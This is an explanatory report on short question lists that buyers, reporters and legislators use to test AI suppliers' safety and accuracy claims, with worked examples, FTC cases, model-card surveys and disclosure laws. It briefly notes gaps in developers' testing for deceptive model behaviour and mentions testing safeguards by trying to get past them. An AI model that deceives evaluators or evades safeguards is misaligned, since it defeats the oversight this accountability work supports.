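# Short question lists for non-specialists who must judge AI developers' safety and readiness claims

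## What is being asked, by whom, and what it would mean for a question list to work

Question lists for artificial intelligence (AI) are short, fixed sets of questions, usually three to twenty-five, that non-specialists put to the companies that build or sell AI systems. Non-specialists here are people who have to act on a company's claims but lack the technical training to test them, even if they are experts in another field, such as law or medicine. Government departments, charities and universities publish the lists for buyers, legislators, journalists and patients, among others. Typical questions ask what a system is for, what data went into it and whom it could harm. Researchers and officials disagree about how well the lists help people tell a well-supported claim from an empty one.

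Suppose a city employee has to choose a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits. The employee asks about risks, and the sales representative says the product is safe and accurate. Suppliers make similar claims in writing. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of questionnaires that AI suppliers filled in for US local governments, quotes one supplier saying its design "ensures you can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically" and another reporting "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

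Buyers are also uncertain. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, some of whom did not know what to ask, while others asked but could not use the reply. One privacy specialist's department requests a model's R-squared value (roughly, how much of the variation in an outcome the model's predictions account for), and she wondered how anyone there would know a good one. Another employee's team had recently bought a chatbot service without discussing with the seller that it might give wrong information.

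The sales representative may not know the answers either. The developer builds an AI system, and the supplier that sells it may have built none of it. Many firms that sell to cities build their product on a large model from another company, and some told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not see what data that company had used.

### Who asks, and what they can do with an answer

A buyer's most direct power is to refuse to buy. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, an IT director given the pseudonym Rebecca asked an AI supplier for basic information about its model's performance. The supplier replied that the information was "proprietary". Her city's policy classed that as an unacceptable answer, and she did not buy. Elsewhere, employees who ran their city's AI reviews had no say over the final decision, and purchases went ahead after suppliers had fallen short of the city's standards.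 Staff often adopt free and cheap tools without anyone asking the questions, because they can get them without a tender or a negotiated contract.

Other non-specialists who must judge these claims have different powers from the buyer's. A reporter can publish a company's claim alongside its answer or its refusal to answer. A legislator can turn a question that companies ignore into one they must answer by law. Someone harmed by the system can sue, and a judge who may know no more about machine learning than the city employee must then decide how much weight to give the company's claim. Patients have less leverage, but they can ask their doctor how much a recommendation relied on software. HealthExec's *10 questions clinicians—and patients—ought to ask about every AI they encounter* describes a guide from institutes in South Korea, Britain and Singapore that offers the same questions to clinicians,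 patients, policymakers and journalists.

These people need different things from an answer. A reporter may need only a discrepancy worth printing, but a buyer has to decide by a deadline whether to sign a contract.

### Safe, ready, weak, false

"Safe and accurate" combines two kinds of claim. A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause a particular harm, or that a safeguard prevents it, such as that the chatbot will not disclose a resident's home address. "Safe" alone can't be tested because it doesn't specify a harm. A readiness claim is a claim that a system works well enough for a given task in a given setting, such as that the chatbot answers nine in ten questions about this city's permits correctly. A chatbot could meet that standard and still disclose home addresses.

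US advertising law sets a higher standard of evidence for safety claims than for other product claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, expects competent and reliable evidence for any objective claim about a product. In its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, it asks for scientific evidence to support claims about safety features.

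The case of Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text, shows how much a readiness claim depends on its setting. Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers of the underlying model had tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. In testing, it was around 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text.

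A claim is weak if the developer's evidence does not support it, whether or not the claim later proves false. Suppose the permit chatbot's supplier never tested it and chose 90% because the figure sounded right. If the city later measures 91%, the claim was weak but true. Now suppose the supplier tested carefully and reported 90%, and the council then rewrote the permit rules. The claim was sound when the supplier made it but had become false by the spring.

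The FTC draws the same distinction. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), a company breaks the law if it publishes a claim without a reasonable basis, even if later evidence supports the claim, though the agency may then choose not to pursue the matter. What counts as reasonable depends on, among other things, the consequences of a false claim, the cost of producing evidence and the amount of evidence that experts in the field expect. Weakness is therefore a matter of degree. A claim about a chatbot that gives out park opening hours needs less evidence than a claim about one that explains eviction notices.

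The FTC's complaint against Workado alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time. The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

A question list is better suited to finding weakly supported claims than false ones. Questions asked before a purchase can uncover only evidence that already exists, and claims are often shown to be false only later. A product's failure therefore does not by itself prove that better questions would have caught the problem.

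### Asking for a record, asking about a test

The city employee can ask the supplier that reports 90% accuracy a documentation question, which the supplier answers by producing or pointing to a record. For example, the employee can ask whether there is a test report, a description of the training data, or a model card (or system card), which is the developer's published description of a model or system, its uses, its tests and its limits.

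Or the employee can ask a method question, about how the supplier tested the claim and why the test supports it. What counted as a correct answer? Who wrote the test questions, and were they in the system's training data? How well do the city's current web pages answer the same questions? Suppose the chatbot answered 900 of the supplier's 1,000 questions correctly. The score would be 90% whether the 100 errors were scattered evenly or included every question about appealing a refusal. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the approach for policymakers in three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

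The two kinds of question overlap, because a test report is a document about method and a good model card describes tests as well as data. The Australian Government's guide *Questions to ask AI suppliers* deliberately mixes them. It suggests asking how the supplier has tested the system for the buyer's type of use, tells the buyer to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances", and then lists what to get in writing.

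The two kinds of question still differ in when the asker can stop. A documentation question is answered once the record arrives, even if it runs to sixty pages that nobody at city hall can follow. A method question isn't answered until somebody explains why the test bears on the claim, and a fluent representative can do that persuasively without any record to support it. Either kind can draw a non-answer: a blank, a refusal such as the one Rebecca got, or a reply so general that it would fit almost any system.

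### Hits and false alarms

Whether a list "reliably exposes" weak claims depends on its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. An asker flags a claim if, after asking the questions and reading the answers, they judge that the evidence does not support it. The hit rate is the share of weak claims that the asker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the asker flags. Both rates depend on the asker and the answerer as well as the questions, so the same list could work well for a hospital's chief information officer and badly for a town clerk.

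The numbers in this example are invented. A city considers 100 claims, of which 20 are weak. Using its question list, it flags 80% of the weak claims and 30% of the sound ones, or 16 weak claims and 24 sound ones. So 16 of its 40 flags are right, and 4 of the 60 claims it does not flag are weak.

Whether that is good depends on what the city does with flagged claims. If it rejects them all, it turns away 24 sound claims to stop 16 weak ones. If it only asks for another meeting, it holds 24 unnecessary meetings, which is probably worthwhile. The 4 weak claims that go unflagged may matter more than all of these if one of them concerns a system that decides who gets housing.

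The result also shifts with how common weak claims are, even though the list and the people using it stay the same:

| Weak claims per 100 | Flagged | Of these, weak | Not flagged | Of these, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 20 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 4 (7%) |
| 10 | 35 | 8 (23%) | 65 | 2 (3%) |

If the 20 weak claims were among 1,000 claims instead of 100, the city would flag 310 and be right about 16 of them, or about one in 19. In general, the share of flags that are right is *hw* / (*hw* + *f*(1 − *w*)), where *w* is the share of claims that are weak, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When most claims are weak, most flags are right, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a claim is sound. In the top row, nearly a third of the claims that pass are weak.

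A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this, for question lists or for AI systems. A guide to questioning data science from the British charity Sense about Science (2019) describes a hypothetical airport with 78 million travellers a year, ten of them terrorists. A screening model that labels everybody innocent is over 99% accurate but catches no terrorists. In the invented city, an official who accepted all 100 claims without asking anything would be right about 80. The official with the list is right about 72 (16 weak claims flagged and 56 sound ones passed). Measured by accuracy alone, the list made the official's judgments worse, although it caught four-fifths of the weak claims.

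How much an asker learns from a flag depends on how far the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. In the example, a weak claim is 2.7 times as likely as a sound one to be flagged. But if cautious lawyers at good and bad companies alike removed anything specific, and the asker flagged every vague reply, both rates would be equally high and the asker would learn nothing from a flag. A high hit rate alone is easy to get, since flagging every claim achieves 100%.

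### Uses that need no detection

A question list can be useful without catching any weak claims if it starts a conversation, which is the aim that Science Foundation Ireland's *Vetting the data revolution* (2019) gives for the Sense about Science guide. Kuehnert and colleagues reach a similar view of the supplier questionnaires they studied. A city privacy specialist told them that one supplier gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted that the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

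A list can also put a statement on record. Much of the Australian guide covers what to get in writing, such as incident-reporting times and whether the supplier will train models on the customer's data. Written terms matter later. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted a contract they had negotiated, but only after the system had caused harm. A supplier that would otherwise claim 90% may also claim 80% if it has to sign the statement. If so, the list would make weak claims rarer without anyone seeing a flag.

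Some questions are for the asker to answer. NHS's *What problem are you trying to solve*, a chapter of a buyer's guide for the English health service, asks the buyer to explain why the problem needs AI at all and whether anyone could check the system's outputs against evidence. A buyer who cannot do this may be better off with something simpler. The foreword to NHSX's *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, the official edition of the same guide, also expresses hope for buyers "who know when to seek expert input". A list that leads its user to consult an expert is useful even if the user understood none of the answers.

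### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a non-specialist should do when a supplier says "safe and accurate". Advocates of plain questions hold that asking about purpose, data and harm lets any attentive person notice when a claim has little support. Others would ask for documents, because answers are easy to give and count only once they are in a record that others can check and hold against the company. Advocates of method questions would ask what the developer tested and whether that matches the claim, because they think a claim is only as reliable as the test that supports it. Others would leave the judging to an independent evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests the system or reviews the evidence, because developers have a stake in the result and non-specialists lack the skill.

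They disagree on three factual questions, which are whether developers give specific answers, whether non-specialists can tell a good answer from a bad one, and whether the questions would have caught claims that later failed. Unless developers answer specifically and non-specialists can judge the answers, a list's hit rate cannot rise much above its false-alarm rate. Checking a list against past failures is the closest available test of whether it works as a whole, but few researchers have done this directly. Much of the evidence comes from courts, auditing and psychology, where people also have to judge experts they cannot check, and it applies to AI only as far as the situations are alike.

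## The case for plain questions about purpose, data and harm

A city employee choosing a permit chatbot knows less about machine learning than the supplier's engineers but more about permits. The employee knows that residents ask about decks and fences in half-sentences, some of them in Spanish, and that someone wrongly told a deck needs no permit may have to tear it down. People who favour plain questions think this knowledge is enough to catch many bad claims. In their view, AI systems often fail because the developer built them for a different job, trained them on unsuitable data or made no plan for errors. An outsider can notice any of these problems without knowing how the software works.

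In a guide for reporters in the Columbia Journalism Review, the computational linguist Emily Bender recalls a news story that quoted an AI vendor on how its tool would revolutionize mental health care. She says the experts on that claim are people who know how therapy works. The guide also describes Social Sentinel, a company that claimed its model could detect students at risk of harming themselves or others from their social media posts. Experts told reporters at the *Dallas Morning News* that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. A school counsellor could have pointed out that a post reveals too little.

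Advocates of plain questions argue that many claims fail before they reach full technical scrutiny, and that an hour's conversation may be enough to find this out. Their argument doesn't require the questions to catch every problem. NHSX warns buyers that full scrutiny of a manufacturer's performance claims takes "relatively detailed technical knowledge".

### The main lists

The 2019 Sense about Science guide has three questions: where does it come from, what assumptions are being made, and can it bear the weight being put on it? The first covers purpose as well as data, because the asker should find out what question the data can answer. The third is about whether a result is good enough for the decision that depends on it.

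The ten questions from NHSX replaced a shorter checklist that its AI Lab published in May 2020, as suppliers approached health organisations during the pandemic. Only a few of the ten concern the product, mainly whether it meets regulatory standards, performs as the manufacturer claims and will work in practice. Most of the others concern the buyer's organisation, such as whether staff will support the project.

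*Ten Questions on AI Risk*, prepared by the law firm bnh.ai and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, is for companies that use AI models they did not build and often lack the technical staff to oversee them. It says there is no "one size fits all" answer, and each company is meant to adapt the questions.

Australia's National AI Centre runs the website that carries *Questions to ask AI suppliers*. According to GovTech Review's *National AI Centre launches online portal aimed at SMEs* (2026), the site serves businesses, not-for-profits and other organisations. The July 2026 edition has 46 questions, four of them optional, with instructions to choose the ones that matter for the reader's task. Each of the nine groups has notes on what to check for in an answer and what to get in writing.

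The World Ethical Data Foundation's *Me-We-It* is a much longer list of questions for developers to ask themselves. It had 84 when it came out in 2023.

| List | Date | Audience | Questions | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense about Science | 2019 | Journalists, politicians and other decision-makers | 3 | A clear data source, open discussion of assumptions, a test on new data and a comparison with the existing method |
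| NHSX | 2020, reissued since | Health service managers, clinicians and procurement staff | 10 | A stated intended use, a test on data the model has not seen and a comparison with current practice |
| Future of Privacy Forum and bnh.ai | 2021 | Companies using models that others built | 10 | Each company decides |
| *Questions to ask AI suppliers* | July 2026 | Businesses and not-for-profits | 46, to choose from | Signs to check for in each group, plus terms to get in writing |
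| World Ethical Data Foundation | 2023 | AI developers | 84 | Not stated; developers save their answers to review later |

The 84 questions that developers ask themselves include all the plain ones: what the model is for, how they sourced the training data and whether they have a plan for the worst case. But these are scattered among many others, some of which make sense only as private reflection. For example, an engineer might usefully ask, "Do I feel rushed or pressured to input data from questionable sources?", but a buyer would learn little by putting that to a sales representative. A later version of the list has 93 entries, five of which are variations on whether the data or outputs contain personal or copyrighted material.

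The extra length doesn't make the list more specific. *Responsible AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the questions user-friendly and a useful starting point for a company's code of ethics, but "still very general".

A longer list can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose a careful supplier has a 5% chance of answering each question poorly, perhaps because it misread a word, and the asker flags a claim after one poor answer. If the slips are independent, the chance of flagging a sound claim is 1 − 0.95^*n* for a list of *n* questions. That is 14% for three questions, 40% for ten and almost 99% for 84. The asker could forgive a few poor answers, but then a supplier could dodge the three questions that matter and still pass by answering the other 81 well.

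Vince Lynch, who came up with the idea for the 84 questions according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, condensed them into a much shorter version. Information Age's *84 questions to ask before training an AI model* reports that he began with what developers want the model to do, then asked where the data comes from and how people will test the output.

### How each question finds a weakness

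To use the purpose question, the asker writes down the job the system will do, who will use it and where. The supplier then says what the developer built it to do. If the two descriptions differ, as they did for Workado's AI-text detector, good results on the original job may be weak evidence that the system will do the new one well.

The same mismatch can occur with a dataset. The Sense about Science guide describes British data that link graduates' earnings to their student records. Policymakers have tried to use these data to decide how to fund universities, but the data don't include graduates' occupations. A university that trains nurses and teachers therefore looks worse than one whose graduates go into corporate law, however well it teaches.

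In medicine, buyers can find a written answer to the purpose question in the manufacturer's statement of intended use, which appears in a device's instructions and certificates. NHSX tells them to look for this statement and to be clear about what counts as misuse. It also tells them to check that they agree with the manufacturer's risk rating, and its guide provides a flow chart for this. One question in the chart is whether decisions based on the software could cause death, which a hospital manager can answer without knowing how the software works.

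The data question takes a little more work, because the asker has to find out where the data came from, list the people the system will affect, and check whether anyone is missing from the data or has records that might mislead. In another example from the Sense about Science guide, officials in Boston used a phone app that detected potholes as drivers hit them. Older and poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones, so their streets were less likely to get repairs, a problem people could spot without inspecting the app's code.

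Records may preserve an earlier bias, so counting who is in the data isn't always enough. The Columbia Journalism Review guide describes a résumé-filtering model that Amazon researchers built and then scrapped in 2017 after finding that it discriminated against women. They had trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were mostly men. Adding more records of the same hiring decisions would not have helped. Someone who had worked in the company's personnel office could have predicted what the model would learn.

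To ask about harm, the asker starts with an error that is bound to happen eventually, such as a resident getting a wrong answer about building a deck. The asker then asks who will notice the error, who can correct it, how quickly, and who will pay if the resident has already built the deck. "A human is always in the loop" answers none of these questions. A useful reply names a person or office, an action and a deadline. *Questions to ask AI suppliers* has buyers ask who could suffer if the system makes errors and who is responsible for fixing incidents. NHSX adds a question about the supplier's plan if performance drifts beyond a margin the buyer finds acceptable.

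The person asking may also know better than the developer which errors matter most. NHSX explains that in early breast cancer screening, missing a tumour may be the main concern, although too many false alarms would make the tool useless for sorting patients. Later in a patient's care, false alarms may matter more because they can lead to unnecessary treatment. A supplier that quotes one accuracy figure for both stages has not considered how each type of error harms patients at each stage.

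A missing remedy counts against the claim that the chatbot is ready for residents to use, but it does not show that the chatbot is less than 90% accurate.

### Judging a claim without opening the black box

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, argue more generally that outsiders can judge technical claims in *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from their University of Washington course, Calling Bullshit. Someone making a quantitative claim gathers data, feeds them into a statistical or machine-learning procedure and interprets the results. Most people can't follow the procedure, the "black box", and feel that they have no right to question the claim. Bergstrom and West think that the fault usually lies in the data or in the interpretation of the results, which a careful reader can check without understanding the procedure.

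Their example of bad data is software that supposedly detects criminality from faces. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* examines a 2016 paper in which two engineering researchers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, reported that their programs could tell criminals from non-criminals with nearly 90% accuracy using only a headshot. Wu and Zhang also wrote that a computer, unlike a human judge, brings no biases to the task.

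Wu and Zhang had about 1,100 photographs of non-criminals and 730 of criminals, all Chinese men aged 18 to 55. A program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have been right about 60% of the time. Their programs did better than that, so they had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but their accuracy didn't show what the difference was.

Bergstrom and West asked where the photographs came from. The criminals' pictures were ID photographs that police departments had published or supplied. The researchers had collected the non-criminals' pictures from the web, many probably from company pages or professional profiles, where people choose pictures that make a good impression. Nobody had chosen the convicted men's pictures that way. Because the two groups' pictures came from different sources, a program could score well by telling the sources apart, without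 learning anything about crime.

The label was also a problem because Wu and Zhang had photographs of men whom courts had convicted, who had not necessarily committed crimes. Bergstrom and West cite research suggesting that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If the judges and occasional jurors in Chinese trials share that bias, the programs might have learned which facial features make a conviction more likely.

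The results supported the same conclusion. According to the paper, criminals had inner eye corners that were closer together, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a more curved upper lip. When people smile, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens, which would account for two of the three differences. In the paper's six sample photographs, the criminals were frowning or scowling and the other men were smiling faintly. The composite faces Wu and Zhang generated from their data showed a similar contrast. Bergstrom and West concluded that the programs were identifying each photograph's source, largely by whether the man was smiling.

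Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions, and that they and their colleagues thought the non-criminals looked more relaxed rather than happier. They had also relabelled the photographs at random and found that the programs could no longer separate the two groups, which suggests that the 90% accuracy was not a fluke of a small sample. But random relabelling puts police and web photographs into both groups, so this test can't show whether the programs had relied on where the photographs came from. Wu and Zhang conceded that they could not control for the men's social class and that accuracy would probably fall if they could. They also called taking convictions at face value "a serious oversight".

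Bergstrom and West saw only a handful of the original photographs, and their theory that the programs were detecting smiles may be wrong. The claim that the programs could recognize criminals is still weak, because the evidence cannot show whether they detected criminality or only which pictures came from the police. Someone who notices this can doubt the claim without working out what the programs were detecting.

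The example gives only limited support to plain questions. Bergstrom and West didn't use any expertise in machine learning, but they teach people to find flaws in quantitative arguments, so they are not typical non-specialists. Wu and Zhang had also published where their photographs came from, which a supplier may refuse to disclose. Bergstrom and West believe that training data are at fault more often than the algorithm, but they give no count of cases to support this.

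Plain questions can also raise false alarms, because an outsider can find some difference between the training data and the real world for almost any system, including good ones. The difference was so damaging here because it corresponded exactly to the answer the programs had to give. If the police and the websites had each supplied criminals and non-criminals in the same proportions, telling the sources apart would not have helped the programs. To avoid rejecting sound claims, askers should therefore check whether the flaw they found could have produced the result.

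The sexual orientation study shows how a claim can fail in the conclusion drawn from its results. The researchers trained a program on photographs from a dating site and found that it guessed people's orientation better than human judges recruited online. They concluded that faces contain information that the human brain cannot perceive. Calling Bullshit accepts the data and the method for the sake of argument and questions only this conclusion. The program had learned from thousands of photographs, while the human judges had no practice at the task. Bergstrom and West compare it to a program that learns blackjack from a video feed and then beats novices. The program would win because the novices made bad bets, not because the cards carried marks that only a machine could see.

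A buyer can use the same reasoning when a supplier says its software outperforms people, by asking which people it was compared with and how much practice they had had. For the permit chatbot, the useful comparison is with the clerks who answer the phones now.

### When a fluent answer says nothing

Suppliers can prepare for a well-known list. A company could write one paragraph about its mission, another about diverse, high-quality data and a third about human oversight, and use them for every product it sells. Some of the advice on judging answers may reward this. *Questions to ask AI suppliers* treats a plain-language explanation of the main risks and a willingness to discuss limitations as good signs, but a skilled sales representative can offer both even when the product is bad.

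Advocates of plain questions reply that the asker should listen for particulars. One simple check is to put a competitor's name into the answer and see whether it still sounds true. Any developer could say "We train on diverse data." An answer like "We tested it on 600 questions that residents of two cities typed last year" is specific to one developer, and the employee can follow up by asking whether those cities were anything like this one and whether any of the residents wrote in Spanish.

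The Australian list's notes on what to record also help, because a reply that sounds complete in a meeting can turn out to lack detail when it is written down. For example, a supplier that has promised to handle problems promptly must either give a number of hours or leave the space blank. This is also a reason to ask for documents.

None of this protects the employee from an answer that is specific but false. An employee who is told that a test had 600 questions still can't tell whether it was fair, or whether it took place at all. Judging that requires comparing the claim with the test in the way Salaudeen and colleagues recommend. Suppliers' replies to the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a questionnaire for companies selling AI to US local governments, provide some evidence of how often suppliers give even this much detail.

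### When a model has no single purpose

Plain questions work best on a system that does one job. Software that looks for tumours has an intended use and was developed using a set of scans. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, write code and discuss symptoms, so if a reporter asks what it is for, the developer may truthfully answer "almost anything". Bender told the Columbia Journalism Review that companies were presenting their products as "everything machines", and added, "You can't test that claim." Developers also train these models on more text than anyone could describe in an answer.

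The best reply to this objection is to ask about the use instead of the model. The city is buying answers to questions about permits, and the supplier can say whether it has tested those. If the supplier will only say that the underlying model is excellent at everything, the employee has learned that the supplier may have no evidence about permits. *Questions to ask AI suppliers* takes this approach in its question about testing, and it also has buyers ask whether the training data are relevant to their industry and task.

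The data question has to change as well, because a supplier may not be able to see what data went into the model it builds on. But it should know which documents its chatbot uses to answer questions, and for the permit office these may matter more than the training data. The employee can ask whether the chatbot uses the current permit rules and who replaces them when the council changes something. The model may also have learned other cities' rules in training, which the employee is unlikely to discover by asking for a description of the training data. It would be more useful to ask what the chatbot does when the city's own pages don't contain the answer.

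The harm question needs the least adjustment, because harm depends mainly on how the tool is used. An invented rule is a nuisance in a brainstorming tool, but it could lead someone to lose their home if the tool explains eviction notices.

Asking what a model will be used for works less well for people who aren't buying anything. A legislator questioning the developer of a general-purpose model may want to know whether its safeguards stop people from getting help with a cyberattack. That question concerns anyone who might use the model, so there is no single use to ask about. The legislator can still use plain questions to make the developer specify which attacks and what kind of attacker it means, and what it will do if the safeguards fail. But plain questions can't establish whether the safeguards work, because someone has to test that by trying to get past them.

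## The case for asking for documents

If a sales representative tells the city employee that the developer tested the permit chatbot on 600 questions, the employee may have only a memory of the conversation when something goes wrong. People who favour asking for documents want the claim in a record with a date and an author. They accept that the employee can't judge whether the test was fair, but the employee can check whether a record exists, when someone wrote it, where its data came from, and whether it covers the city's intended use.

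These checks can show that a report doesn't support the supplier's claim. A test report from March 2024 describes a different product if the supplier has since moved its chatbot to another company's model. A report on parking permits doesn't support a claim about building permits. The employee can find either problem by reading the first page.

Advocates also point out that the supplier can't revise a record after a complaint without leaving two versions, and that a lawyer, reporter or engineer can examine it later even if the employee never understood it.

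Writing things down may also improve the product. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documents and 22 papers with evidence on how such documents work in practice. They explain that writing a record can lead developers to make different decisions about preventing harm. They also warn that details such as how people labelled the data or which reviews took place may be very hard to reconstruct later. A supplier that starts writing its test report only when the city asks for it may therefore be guessing at parts of it.

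### Datasheets and model cards

Much of current practice goes back to two proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated one of them, *Datasheets for Datasets*, in 2018. They noted that electronic components come with a datasheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and argued that datasets should have one too. Their questions cover the life of a dataset: why it was created and who paid for it; what it contains and what is missing; whether the people in it consented; how it was cleaned or labelled; what it should not be used for; and who will correct errors.

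In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed the model card, a similar record for trained models. It covers a model's uses, tests and limits, who built it, the data behind it and any ethical concerns. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report test results by group, such as age or skin type, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some people.

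"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists finding smiling photos as a suitable use but excludes detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the pictures judged only how the faces looked. An employer considering the program for measuring job applicants' enthusiasm could reject it based on that exclusion.

How much a reader learns depends on how the developer fills in the form. Here is a poor entry for the permit chatbot's training data, invented for illustration: "A large and diverse collection of high-quality public and proprietary text." An invented good entry might read:

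"This dataset contains 14,200 questions emailed to the building departments of two Ohio cities from January 2021 to March 2024, with the staff's replies. We removed names and street addresses. About 3% of the questions are in Spanish. The dataset does not include phone or counter enquiries. Two permit clerks checked 500 of the replies and found 31 wrong, which we deleted. We have added nothing since March 2024. The dataset is not suitable for questions about appeals."

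The employee can use nearly every sentence of the good entry. The city may have changed its rules since March 2024, and its Spanish-speaking residents may mostly contact it by phone. The clerks' check is also worrying because the developer deleted only the errors in the sample. If the other 13,700 replies have the same error rate, about 850 of them are wrong.

The good entry therefore gives the employee more reasons for doubt than the poor one. A buyer who counts admitted flaws would choose the vague developer over the careful one, so the case for asking for documents depends on readers treating a missing detail as worse than an unflattering one.

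Real entries are often closer to the poor example. The system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes the training data in terms that most of OpenAI's competitors could also use: publicly available information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

### How complete the records are

The largest count of model cards is now old. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered 74,970 models uploaded by October 2022 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Of these, 32,111 had a model card, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads.

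The cards covered training far more often than limitations or evaluation. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. The last two were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, with limitations in 39% of cards and evaluation in 47%.

Even these figures overstate what a reader could learn, because a section counted as present however little it contained. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found that only about a third of the training sections discussed the training data, or roughly one card in four overall. Settings such as batch size came up more often, though they matter to an engineer and hardly at all to a buyer.

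Lack of time only partly excuses developers for sparse documentation. As an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had very short cards or none, averaging 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models whose cards were unchanged. But a card an outsider writes in 40 minutes can include only what is already public or easy to find.

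*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a newer and smaller survey, scored the public documents for 50 models, giving the most weight to safety. Three language models graded each item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decided. A few large developers reached about 80%, while most scored below 60%.

The biggest gaps were in tests for deceptive behaviour, invented facts and risks to children. Each of these items was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50. The models lost more than half the points on each: 148 on deception, 124 on invented facts and 116 on child safety. These scores are rough, because language models did all the grading and the paper counts 23 items although its table of weights lists 36.

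The same team found 947 different section names in its review of model documents, including 97 just for information about use. An employee who searches a card for "limitations" and finds nothing may have missed a section under another name, and could wrongly mark down a good record.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a group of mostly university researchers, covers fewer companies in more depth. In the December 2025 edition, Alexander Wan and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. They had also added questions and companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and with what effects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

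In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues placed xAI among the best, at about 80%. Both results could be fair, because the *Atlas* gives a lot of credit for written material about safety tests, while the index has many more questions about data, computing and use. A completeness score therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know which items went into it. Neither score measures whether the documents are true.

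### What the law now requires

Until recently, developers could choose what to document. Two California laws, AB 2013 and SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act now require some of them to produce particular records.

| Law | Who must write | What they must write | Who can read it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A summary of the training data | Anyone | January 2026 |
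| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A summary of the training content | Anyone | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| EU AI Act | The same developers, with exceptions for some open models | Technical documentation | Regulators on request; companies building on the model get their own version | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with the most computing power | A report on each new model and, from the largest companies, a safety framework | Anyone, with redactions | January 2026 |

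AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer. The required summary of training data must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, and when the developer collected them. The summary can be brief, and the developer may give the amount of data as a general range. The law has no penalty of its own.

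QuillBot, which sells writing software, has a help page on training data with eleven questions that closely match the topics in the law. They include when the company collected its data, how it uses synthetic data, and whether the data contain "aggregate consumer information", a term the page takes from California's Civil Code. Headings like these let a non-specialist quickly see whether a topic is missing. But a company could cover every topic and still give vague answers, such as "various public sources" instead of a list of the sources.

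The EU's rules are more exact in places. In its template for the public summary, the European Commission requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of internet domains, by amount of content, from which they copied text and images. A reporter can look for a particular website in that list. The technical documentation contains more, but the public has no right to see it. A supplier building a permit chatbot on the model should receive information about the model's capabilities and limits, so the city employee can reasonably ask the supplier what it was told. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

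SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks. If they redact any of it to protect trade secrets or security, they must say why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

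SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It bars the largest companies from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rule clearly does not cover a supplier's claim that a chatbot answers 90% of permit questions correctly.

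None of these laws would require that supplier to show the city any evidence for its 90% figure, but the employee could still learn something about the underlying model through them.

### Answers that become evidence

A written claim can matter even when nobody can check it when it is made. Suppose a developer writes that staff watch every test of a dangerous model. Neither a buyer nor a reporter can confirm this. Two years later, an accident, a former employee or a court order may reveal what the staff were doing. People could then compare that with the written claim, whereas if the developer had made the claim only in conversation, they would be arguing about what it had said.

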